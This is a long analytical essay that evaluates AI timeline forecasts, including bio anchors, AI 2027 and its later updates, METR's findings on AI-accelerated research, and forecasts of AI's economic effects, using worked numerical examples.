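1. Estimate the need. Computing power here means the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³. Nobody could measure what human-level AI would take, so Cotra borrowed guesses from biology. Some started from the human brain and varied the length of task the AI must plan for, from seconds to years. The largest, about 10⁴⁵, counted all the computing that animal brains did in the course of evolution. Cotra gave each guess a weight and combined them.

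2. Estimate the growth in supply. Developers spend more each year, chips get cheaper, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Multiplying these growth rates gives the growth in effective computing power.

3. Find the year in which supply reaches the need.

If the training compute required is 10³⁵ operations, twelve factors of ten above GPT-3, and effective computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, then each year adds 0.56 factors of ten (the base-10 logarithm of 3.6). Supply reaches the requirement after about 21.6 years, around 2042. Cotra's full model assigned probabilities to many possible requirements, let growth slow in later decades, and had a median in the early 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

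In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Cotra's and Davidson's models with data that Epoch AI had collected since. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses his comparison. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective computing power would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were nearly right about spending and chip prices but did not account for longer training runs. Their largest error was about algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold. That accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap in growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

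Cotra based the algorithm figure mainly on one study of the computing power needed to match the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. That requirement halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate because gains on a narrow, well-defined task might not carry over to general AI. Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 system is an easy one. In the simple version above, the study's 1.7-fold gain would have given 2038, and the measured threefold gain gives 2033. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

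### One wrong number, or a model that fits any date

Davidson's version gives a median of about 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's figures. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, takes this as proof that one bad estimate can ruin a good model. He has a stake in that conclusion because he also co-wrote AI 2027, a later forecast that builds on similar ideas.

The growth rate was a wrong parameter, and Crox's correction is legitimate because he took the new rate from data on spending, chips and algorithms, which anyone can measure without knowing when human-level AI will arrive. A critic could object that a model this adjustable fits any date. In the simple version, a need of 10³⁰ and 10.7-fold yearly growth give 2027, while a need of 10⁴⁵ and yearly doubling give 2093. The objection would be fatal if Crox had picked the growth rate to reach a date he liked.

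The objection is stronger against the estimate of what such an AI would need, because nobody can measure that until the AI exists. The corrected date of 2030 can't confirm the estimate. Many people in the field now expect a similar date, but they have been watching the same growth, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

The core claim, that AI improves smoothly as effective computing power grows, could have turned out false. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that some new kind of AI would make the calculation irrelevant, but none has so far. Reasoning models changed some trends in 2024, though they run on the same kind of network. Yudkowsky seems to have been right that Cotra's date was too late.

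One wrong number also can't explain the forecast's high confidence. The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now in the middle of the debate. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that it used fixed rates for algorithmic progress and chip prices instead of ranges. In the simple version, the crossing date ranges from 2032 to 2045 if total growth can be anywhere between 3-fold and 11-fold. Cotra had said openly that the algorithm figure was weak, but her model's probabilities didn't reflect that.

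Cotra's later forecasts don't suggest a lasting lean towards slow progress. Most of her benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too high. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast she made in January 2026 that soon looked too low. The best model could then complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert five hours, and her median for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March the best model's figure was about 12 hours, though the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66.

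### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed forecast, told as a dated story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. By the end of 2027 it reaches superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the forecast. The story included many numbers so that people could check them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later, so events could run behind the story without contradicting their forecasts.

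In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%. In the scenario, AI begins to take over coding and then research at the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take 32 months and happen in December 2027. At 75%, it would happen in August 2027.

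Some of the scenario's forecasts were too high and others too low. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace. AI's speed-up of research was well behind the forecast, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start.

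The average depends on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the 15 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concern computing power. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, while averaging over categories gives 58% to 66%. As a hypothetical example, if progress were at 100% of the predicted pace for all seven computing predictions and at 55% for the other eight, in four categories of two, the average would be 76% over predictions and 64% over categories.

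Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging by category because they think computing power matters less than the other measures for tracking AI's progress. Correlated errors are a second reason to do so. If the errors of the seven computing predictions correlate at 0.8, those predictions carry as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. If the errors within each pair of predictions in the other categories correlate at 0.5, those eight predictions carry as much evidence as 5.3 independent ones. Computing power should then get about 18% of the weight. Averaging by category gives it 20%, while averaging by prediction gives it 47%. Averaging by category also made the scenario look worse, which is some reassurance that the graders didn't choose the method to flatter themselves.

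By August the group put the pace at 70% to 90%, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of that range depends on which predictions are counted. The group had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the SWE-bench miss. Old forecasts are weak evidence about the current pace, but dropping them makes the new figure hard to compare with February's. The worst remaining error was on how much the public cares about AI, and the group wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey. One reader trusted the survey more than the group's impression that AI had become more prominent, since its members mostly meet people who follow AI. Another suggestion was to leave public opinion out because it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is sensible, but the group should have decided it before publishing its predictions.

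Even a fixed list would test only part of the framework. Many people who expect no superintelligence soon also expected better coding agents and more revenue in 2025. AI 2027 differs in claiming that AI will speed up its own development until people can't keep up, and nothing in 2025 tested that claim. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the benchmarks track the relevant ability at all. The scenario's figures for the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time are over 100 times higher than those Naam gives for OpenAI's and Google's own research work. Research work is messier than test tasks, so some gap is normal, but a gap that kept growing would be a problem for the framework. Naam finds that the gap grew at OpenAI between June and October.

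### A curve that sets its own date

AI 2027 also came with a numerical model of when AI could replace human programmers. In June 2025 titotal, who later found the error in the LEAP survey, published a long critique of the model, including its assumption that the length of tasks AI can complete may grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next doubling of task length takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 5/0.1 = 50 months, so AI can handle tasks of any length within about four years. If AI starts at one-hour tasks, it reaches tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, after 34 months. If it starts at one-minute tasks, it gets there after 41 months. Starting 60 times lower delays the date by only seven months, compared with 30 if every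 doubling took 5 months. The date therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doublings speed up, and little on the measurements.

titotal also showed that a graph the group had shared on social media did not match what its model typically produced. The group agreed and apologised. It dropped one of its arguments for the faster curve, and accepted that two parts of the model were inconsistent. It defended the curve itself on the grounds that AI able to beat people at tasks of every length must at some point have an unlimited task length. This is a fair argument that the curve must bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has started or how sharp it is.

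Lifland and Kokotajlo later estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the faulty graph. A reader who had seen only the graph would therefore call the forecast a miss, even though the model was close.

### Later, then sooner

The group has since revised its forecasts repeatedly. Coding counts as fully automated when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

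| Update | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The model's date for full automation of coding moves 3 to 5 years later | A new model, with a slower build-up of help from AI in research |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's measurements, and a lower bar |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Two new ways of estimating the date |
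| November 2026 | An AI that can replace all human researchers now likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

Some newspapers took the first change as a retreat. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says those newspaper reports contained substantial errors. The first change came more from rebuilding the model than from anything that happened in AI during 2025.

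Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute part of April's change to new data. METR's newer measurements showed task length growing faster, and the estimated doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. But Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thinks full automation of coding requires, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that alone moves the date about six months sooner. The required task length is a guess, like Cotra's estimate of the computing power required.

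In August the group added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift at full automation at 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation at about May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derives from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be late 2027.

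A third method used revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "independently" gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. That seems a mistake, because he had guessed the inputs to all three, and all three use the same model of how computing power and algorithms grow. If their errors correlate at 0.7, the three methods together provide as much evidence as about 1.25 independent ones. The group acknowledged that its members might have subconsciously leaned towards inputs that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen some results before choosing his inputs.

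### The November miss

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from it that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. The overall pace was 1.9 times that rate, and METR guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7. Even the group's August forecast with the fastest progress, from Kokotajlo's version of the model, put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

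The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) says that when the group recreated AI 2027 with its newer model, the same speed-up arrived around April 2027. By this measure, events had gone from well behind the scenario to about five months ahead of it.

The miss is less certain than it looks because the 1.7 estimate rests on a guess. At the low end of METR's range, a pace of 1.3, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.24. But if the estimate is right, the model was wrong about the present, which is harder to excuse than being wrong about 2035.

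The group looked for the fault in both the model's parameters and its structure. It called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. In the meantime, it relied on several short calculations and a filtered version of the old model.

These calculations estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather depend on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement, its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported gave mid-2028. Most of the calculations draw on evidence from inside Anthropic, so an error in that evidence would shift their dates together.

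#### Keeping the runs that fit

The AI Futures Model simulates many futures, each with randomly chosen values for the uncertain parameters. To filter these runs, the group kept the existing parameter ranges and discarded every run without a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. Half of the remaining runs reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the median date later, because runs that pass only the November test usually have faster growth.

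This is a sensible way to update parameters, and it amounts to Bayes' rule inside one model. But it can't reveal three things.

Filtering a model's runs to keep only those that match events can't show that the model itself is wrong. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the model, which gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and 10% confident in a rival that gave it 20%. After the speed-up happened, they should be 64% confident in the model and 36% confident in the rival. Filtering skips this update because it scales the few surviving runs up to 100%, which discards the 4%.

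The filter also cannot find a cause that no run contains, such as the one-off gain from reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist suggests. It uses METR's figure for AI's share as data, so in every surviving run the speed-up comes from AI doing research, and in most of them the acceleration continues.

The filtering also can't show whether the surviving runs predict well, because the group chose them for matching the latest observation. To test this, one could filter on the data up to May and check what the surviving runs predicted for November. If few came near 1.7, the problem would go beyond the parameter values.

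The filtered runs have an implication that others can check now: in a typical run, AI already has the research judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project mentioned early results from P-Zero Research that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Those results are consistent with the runs, but P-Zero had not published them, and the AI Futures Project had already used them to set its model's parameters, so they don't count as a successful new prediction.

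### Which link the evidence supports

The group now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows it down. Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, objects that they concern only AI's effect on AI research. People who expect superintelligence late mostly doubt the further step to AI that beats top experts in every field, because other fields may need data that is slow to collect.

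When an outcome depends on two steps, its probability is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Suppose METR's report leads two forecasters to raise their probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 20% to 60%. If one thinks the final outcome would then have a 50% chance of following by the end of that year, and the other thinks 10%, the first should go from 10% to 30% for that outcome and the second only from 2% to 6%. Both updates are correct, since the report is not evidence about the second step.

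Tadepalli also tests the first link by working out its implications. For AI to account for most of the speed-up, each researcher would have to work something like seven times as fast. By one model, Anthropic would then rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its latest AI. Few of its researchers would probably agree. Tadepalli suspects that people who report working 12 times as fast would not say they were 1,100% more productive. The speed-up implied by a survey of OpenAI's researchers would raise the overall pace by only 10% to 12%, though Tadepalli thinks the true figure is somewhat higher. This is a good reason to distrust the staff surveys, which the group's uplift method partly relies on.

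Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the first link into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks the evidence makes the first stage look much stronger than before and the second only slightly stronger. For the second stage, the evidence counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps without more computing power, but not against the view that computing power will limit the gains later. The third stage looks a bit stronger, because some of the faster progress seems to have come from research getting easier.

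The loop speeds up if the figures for its three stages multiply to more than 1. Suppose a 1% rise in capability brings 1.2% more labour, each 1% of labour brings 0.7% more effort, and each 1% of effort brings 0.9% more capability. The product is 0.76, so each round adds less than the last. If the figures are 1.5, 0.75 and 1.0, the product is 1.13 and progress keeps accelerating. Lowering the middle figure to 0.6 brings the product down to 0.9, and progress slows again. This is why Davidson can update strongly towards AI soon automating AI research but only moderately towards runaway progress afterwards, and is less convinced of runaway progress than the AI Futures Project is.

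Davidson also points out that people who doubt that AI labour caused the faster progress must still revise some other estimate. Either research has become easier, which strengthens the third stage, or some other input grew faster. Tadepalli suggests that this input could be computing power for experiments, but only Anthropic and METR know how much that grew.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but thinks much of it came late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal pace for months, and people who updated only in November had not listened. Mowshowitz gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

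### Responsive, or barely constrained

The AI Futures Project presents it as a virtue that it has revised its forecasts in both directions. In one sense it is, because forecasters whose revisions always go the same way are updating too slowly. But frequent revisions could also mean that the model hardly limits what its users can believe.

If a consistent forecaster gives an event a probability p, the squared changes in that probability up to the outcome should add up, on average, to p(1 − p). For full automation of coding by the end of 2028, rough probabilities that fit Kokotajlo's published medians might be 55% in April 2025, then 40%, 55%, 57% and 85%. The squared changes add up to 0.12, against an expected total of 0.25 by the time the answer is known, so the revisions are not excessive. The group publishes full distributions, so anyone could do this sum with the real figures.

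A better reason for doubt is that rebuilding the model changed its forecasts more than new data did. The move of 3 to 5 years in December 2025 came mostly from the rebuild, while the new data of early 2026 moved the medians by about a year and a half. If a change of structure matters more than a quarter's evidence, the stated ranges have to include the chance of another such change. Lifland and Halstead do adjust for this. Halstead, for example, lowered the model's 70% chance of full automation by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later, which had worked well before but seems to have made the miss larger in November. Unknown faults in the model are a reason to widen the ranges in both directions.

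The model also did little to bring its builders' forecasts closer together. In August a reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates were no closer than before, even though both men used the same model and saw the same evidence. Lifland called this somewhat concerning. Their guesses about the inputs determined the dates, and METR's report finally brought both men to 2027.

Still, the model made a forecast that could turn out wrong. It gave November's speed-up less than a 4% chance in writing, and within days the group reported that the speed-up had apparently happened. Few AI forecasters have made predictions that can be tested this way. The group's dates for superhuman AI are much harder to test, because they assume that nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose, which the group is urging companies and governments to do. If some companies hold back a model or pause a training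 run, and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, readers will be able to judge the forecast only if the group has said beforehand how much slowing down counts.

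## Forecasts of AI's use and economic effects

Forecasters asked about AI's future capabilities have mostly underestimated them, but the best-known public forecasts about jobs and businesses predicted too much, too soon. The website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Of those five, only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true by its deadline. This record probably overstates how often such forecasts fail, because the site picks the most prominent ones, which tend to be extreme.

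### Four forecasts and where they stand

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals are still short of them. The AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as a miss because the workforce grew, but Hinton's forecast was about how well software reads scans. The growth is evidence against a separate assumption behind his advice, that hospitals need fewer doctors once software reads scans better. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Without a new date, no number of radiologists could show that defence to be wrong.

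In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it in 12 months. The Ledger marks the forecast as a miss. That October, Amodei said it was already true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. A year later, Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote that many companies and teams had basically reached 100%. So the forecast came true late at some companies, though Amodei never said whose code he meant. But AI has not made software engineers obsolete, as many people had expected it to at that point. Narayanan thinks teams now release software moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users.

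Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The Ledger marks this as a miss too, though "may" and "first" make the forecast hard to refute. Agents now do real work inside OpenAI, but the company estimates that they succeed without human help 79% of the time when they monitor training runs and 25% of the time when they write the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

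Driverless cars were the most delayed of all. In April 2019 Elon Musk felt "very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year". Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo, Google's sister company, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The journalists Timothy B. Lee and Ryan Avent made a bet on the technology in 2010 that came due only in March 2026, when Lee won (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

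Todd's rule that events AI company leaders expect in six months take six to 18 months fits Amodei's forecast fairly well, but it would have greatly underestimated the delay in Musk's. Code can be run and checked on a computer, while AI in cars and hospitals has to deal with roads, patients and regulators.

### How much people use AI

The share of work tasks that AI assists with, the most direct measure of its use, was higher than most forecasters expected. Todd reports that most expected 4% by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup found that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. A forecast that half of all workers would use AI and a forecast that it would help with a twentieth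 of their tasks could both be right, so a forecast of "adoption" means little unless it specifies the measure.

Todd sees no large effects on output or employment so far, and had not expected any by now. This is compatible with AI companies' fast growth, because the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July 2026 is less than 0.1% of world output.

### The developers who were slower with AI

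In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial that measured how AI affects people's speed at work, rather than how well it performs on tests. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR chose at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it (95% interval 2% to 39%), and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The economists and machine-learning researchers METR consulted had forecast savings of nearly 40%.

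One reason may be that the task lengths in the tests are based on a different kind of worker. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little background could finish in two hours. People who know a project well need less time, so AI can save them less time.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents data collected on newer tools in late 2025. Programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). Both ranges include zero, but the results probably understate the time saved, because many programmers withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The returning programmers may have achieved the savings they had forecast less than a year late. METR changed the experiment's design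 because a trial that requires people to work without a tool becomes harder to run as the tool improves.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam, who foresaw the solar power boom in 2011, had already doubted that AI would soon improve itself explosively. In November he compared the task lengths implied by benchmarks with those that AI companies report for their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark figures for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the best model on 1 September, Naam puts the benchmark figure at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes.

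The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes gives these estimates of how often agents finished a task with no human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An S-shaped (logistic) curve drawn through October's two figures reaches 80% success at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's number, and 50% at about 2.2 hours. The same method gives 13 minutes at 80% and 51 minutes at 50% for March. Over those seven months, the task length grew by only about 30% at 80% success but 2.6-fold at 50%, doubling every five months, not far from the pace on METR's benchmark. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, but the results suggest that Naam's finding of a widening gap depends on the 80% threshold. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they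 give to agents. If they hand over harder work as they trust agents more, success rates will understate the improvement.

Naam takes up three objections.

- *The benchmark figures may be poor.* Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's capability index into task lengths, and the index does not measure length. METR has few very long tasks, so its own estimates for the best models are rough. An error of several times is plausible, but an error of 33 times is much less so.
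- *Anthropic may be far ahead.* This can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because each compares a company's models with that company's own work. It could matter for forecasts about whichever company leads. Nobody outside can check, since Anthropic publishes no comparable data.
- *Some tasks may be impossible.* Researchers give agents ideas that turn out to be wrong, and no agent could succeed with those. If one task in five was impossible, the October curve for the remaining tasks reaches 80% at about 44 minutes instead of 16. That would shrink a 33-fold gap to about 12-fold.

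The gap is probably real, but smaller than in Naam's headline figures. It should not have surprised METR, which had said that task lengths across all economically valuable work would range over several orders of magnitude. METR (2026) also explained that its tests overstate AI's abilities because they use tasks a computer can grade, and developers train their models heavily on such tasks. People who took METR's chart as a statement about work in general are more responsible for the miss. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes posts that share the chart and suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office staff.

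If task lengths double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 20 months, and the delay grows if the gap does.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements in November. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results favour the view that AI is weaker at judgement than at work a computer can check.

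### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, another computer scientist, had expected such a gap. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but gradually. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) restates their core claim that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than progress in AI's abilities does. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

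Results about AI's abilities are therefore weak evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In September 2025, after GPT-5 had disappointed many people, their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warned readers who had been persuaded by this that they might have misunderstood the thesis. That is consistent, and by the same reasoning the mathematics AI solved in 2026 doesn't refute the thesis either. But a view that test scores can't confirm or refute needs other dated forecasts, and "over decades" is too long to check.

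In a joint article with the AI 2027 team in Asterisk in November 2025, they agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong artificial general intelligence within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. Narayanan has since given a test that could come sooner. Anthropic publishes a chart of how much of its research work AI does, and the share at one high level of automation is rising towards 100%. Narayanan expects no sudden jump when it gets there, because people will still do the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify. A jump in the pace of research at that point would be strong evidence against their view.

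So far the record is mixed. Employment, output and software engineering have behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. AI spread into work somewhat faster than most forecasters had thought, though Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave no figure that this contradicts. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians, describes people's adoption of AI as normal to the point of being boring. The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies. Effects may be gradual only at first, so 18 uneventful months are weak evidence that the next decade will be uneventful.

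### The short-timelines reading

People who expect superhuman AI soon treat a different fact from the same 18 months as decisive. In their view, AI has to transform only the few companies that build it, and the rest of the economy can lag. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic as a sign that AI may be less than a year from fully improving itself (recursive self-improvement, or RSI). Mowshowitz also stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones.

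The normal-technology and short-timelines views expect much the same from national statistics in 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the normal-technology view gave a 95% chance of no large effect on output by now, and the short-timelines view gave 85%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.1 in favour of the normal-technology view, so the lack of a large effect is very weak evidence for it. If the same views gave 10% and 40% chances that Anthropic's pace would double, the doubling favours short timelines by 4 to 1. It is weaker evidence if reinforcement learning caused it, since both views could then have allowed for it. Narayanan would also dispute that a faster rise on an index is the same as faster progress.

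### The link between test scores and use

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. If AI's abilities exceed forecasts while its effects fall short, the forecasters were probably wrong about how ability leads to effects.

In an invented example, AI can do half-hour tasks and assists with 4% of work. Forecasters expect task length to double twice in a year and assume that each doubling adds 3 percentage points to the share of work, so they forecast 10%. Task length doubles four times, but the share reaches only 6%, so the forecast is 4 points too high. With the correct task length, it would have been 16%, which is 10 points too high. Underestimating AI's ability therefore hid most of the error in the assumed link between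 task length and use, since each doubling adds only half a point. This link is a side assumption, so its failure does not refute their core claim.

This reasoning requires the same people to have forecast both AI's abilities and its effects, and mostly they did not. Expert panels underestimated ability and company heads overestimated effects, so comparing the two groups partly compares cautious people with bold ones. Groups that forecast both did not generally expect effects too soon. The AI Digest group was about right on benchmarks but far too low on revenue, and the panel that underestimated test scores also underestimated the share of work that AI assists.

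Daniel Kokotajlo's record does fit the pattern. His *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, four years before AI 2027, is Nardo's main example of technical forecasts holding up better than political ones. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, then agents, and was about right on the size of the largest training run of 2024. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifts people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, but none of these happened to the extent he expected. All three forecasts overestimated AI's effect on opinion, so they may share one false assumption and count as little more than one miss. Some of the hits that Nardo calls mostly technical are about use, such as people adopting AI assistants and companies earning back the cost of training. So the contrast may be between effects that customers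 pay for and effects that depend on politics.

Revenue is the best evidence against the idea that forecasts missed because test scores overstate AI's usefulness. AI 2027, an aggressive forecast, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Customers probably wouldn't have paid so much more than expected if tests greatly overstated what AI does for them. Some of the spending may be on trials or come from a narrow group such as programmers, though, and it is weak evidence about jobs. The link from test scores to spending may be stronger than forecasters assumed, and the link from spending to output and employment weaker or slower.

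The remaining explanations for small effects lead one to expect different things.

| Why effects are smaller than ability suggests | What one should see next |
|---|---|
| Tests overstate what AI can do at work | Agents still fail at messy tasks in firms that have reorganised around them |
| Firms take years to reorganise | Use keeps rising even if ability stalls, and new firms get ahead of old ones |
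| People remain necessary for part of each job | AI does nearly all of some tasks while the number of workers holds up |
| Effects start inside AI companies | Research speeds up there long before national statistics move |

The evidence so far on radiologists and software engineers fits the explanation that people remain necessary, but OpenAI's agents had a 25% success rate on some code, which shows that tests also overstate ability. Forecasters could help separate these explanations by giving three numbers instead of one: the score they expect AI to reach, the share of work it will do if it reaches that score, and the change in jobs if it does that share.
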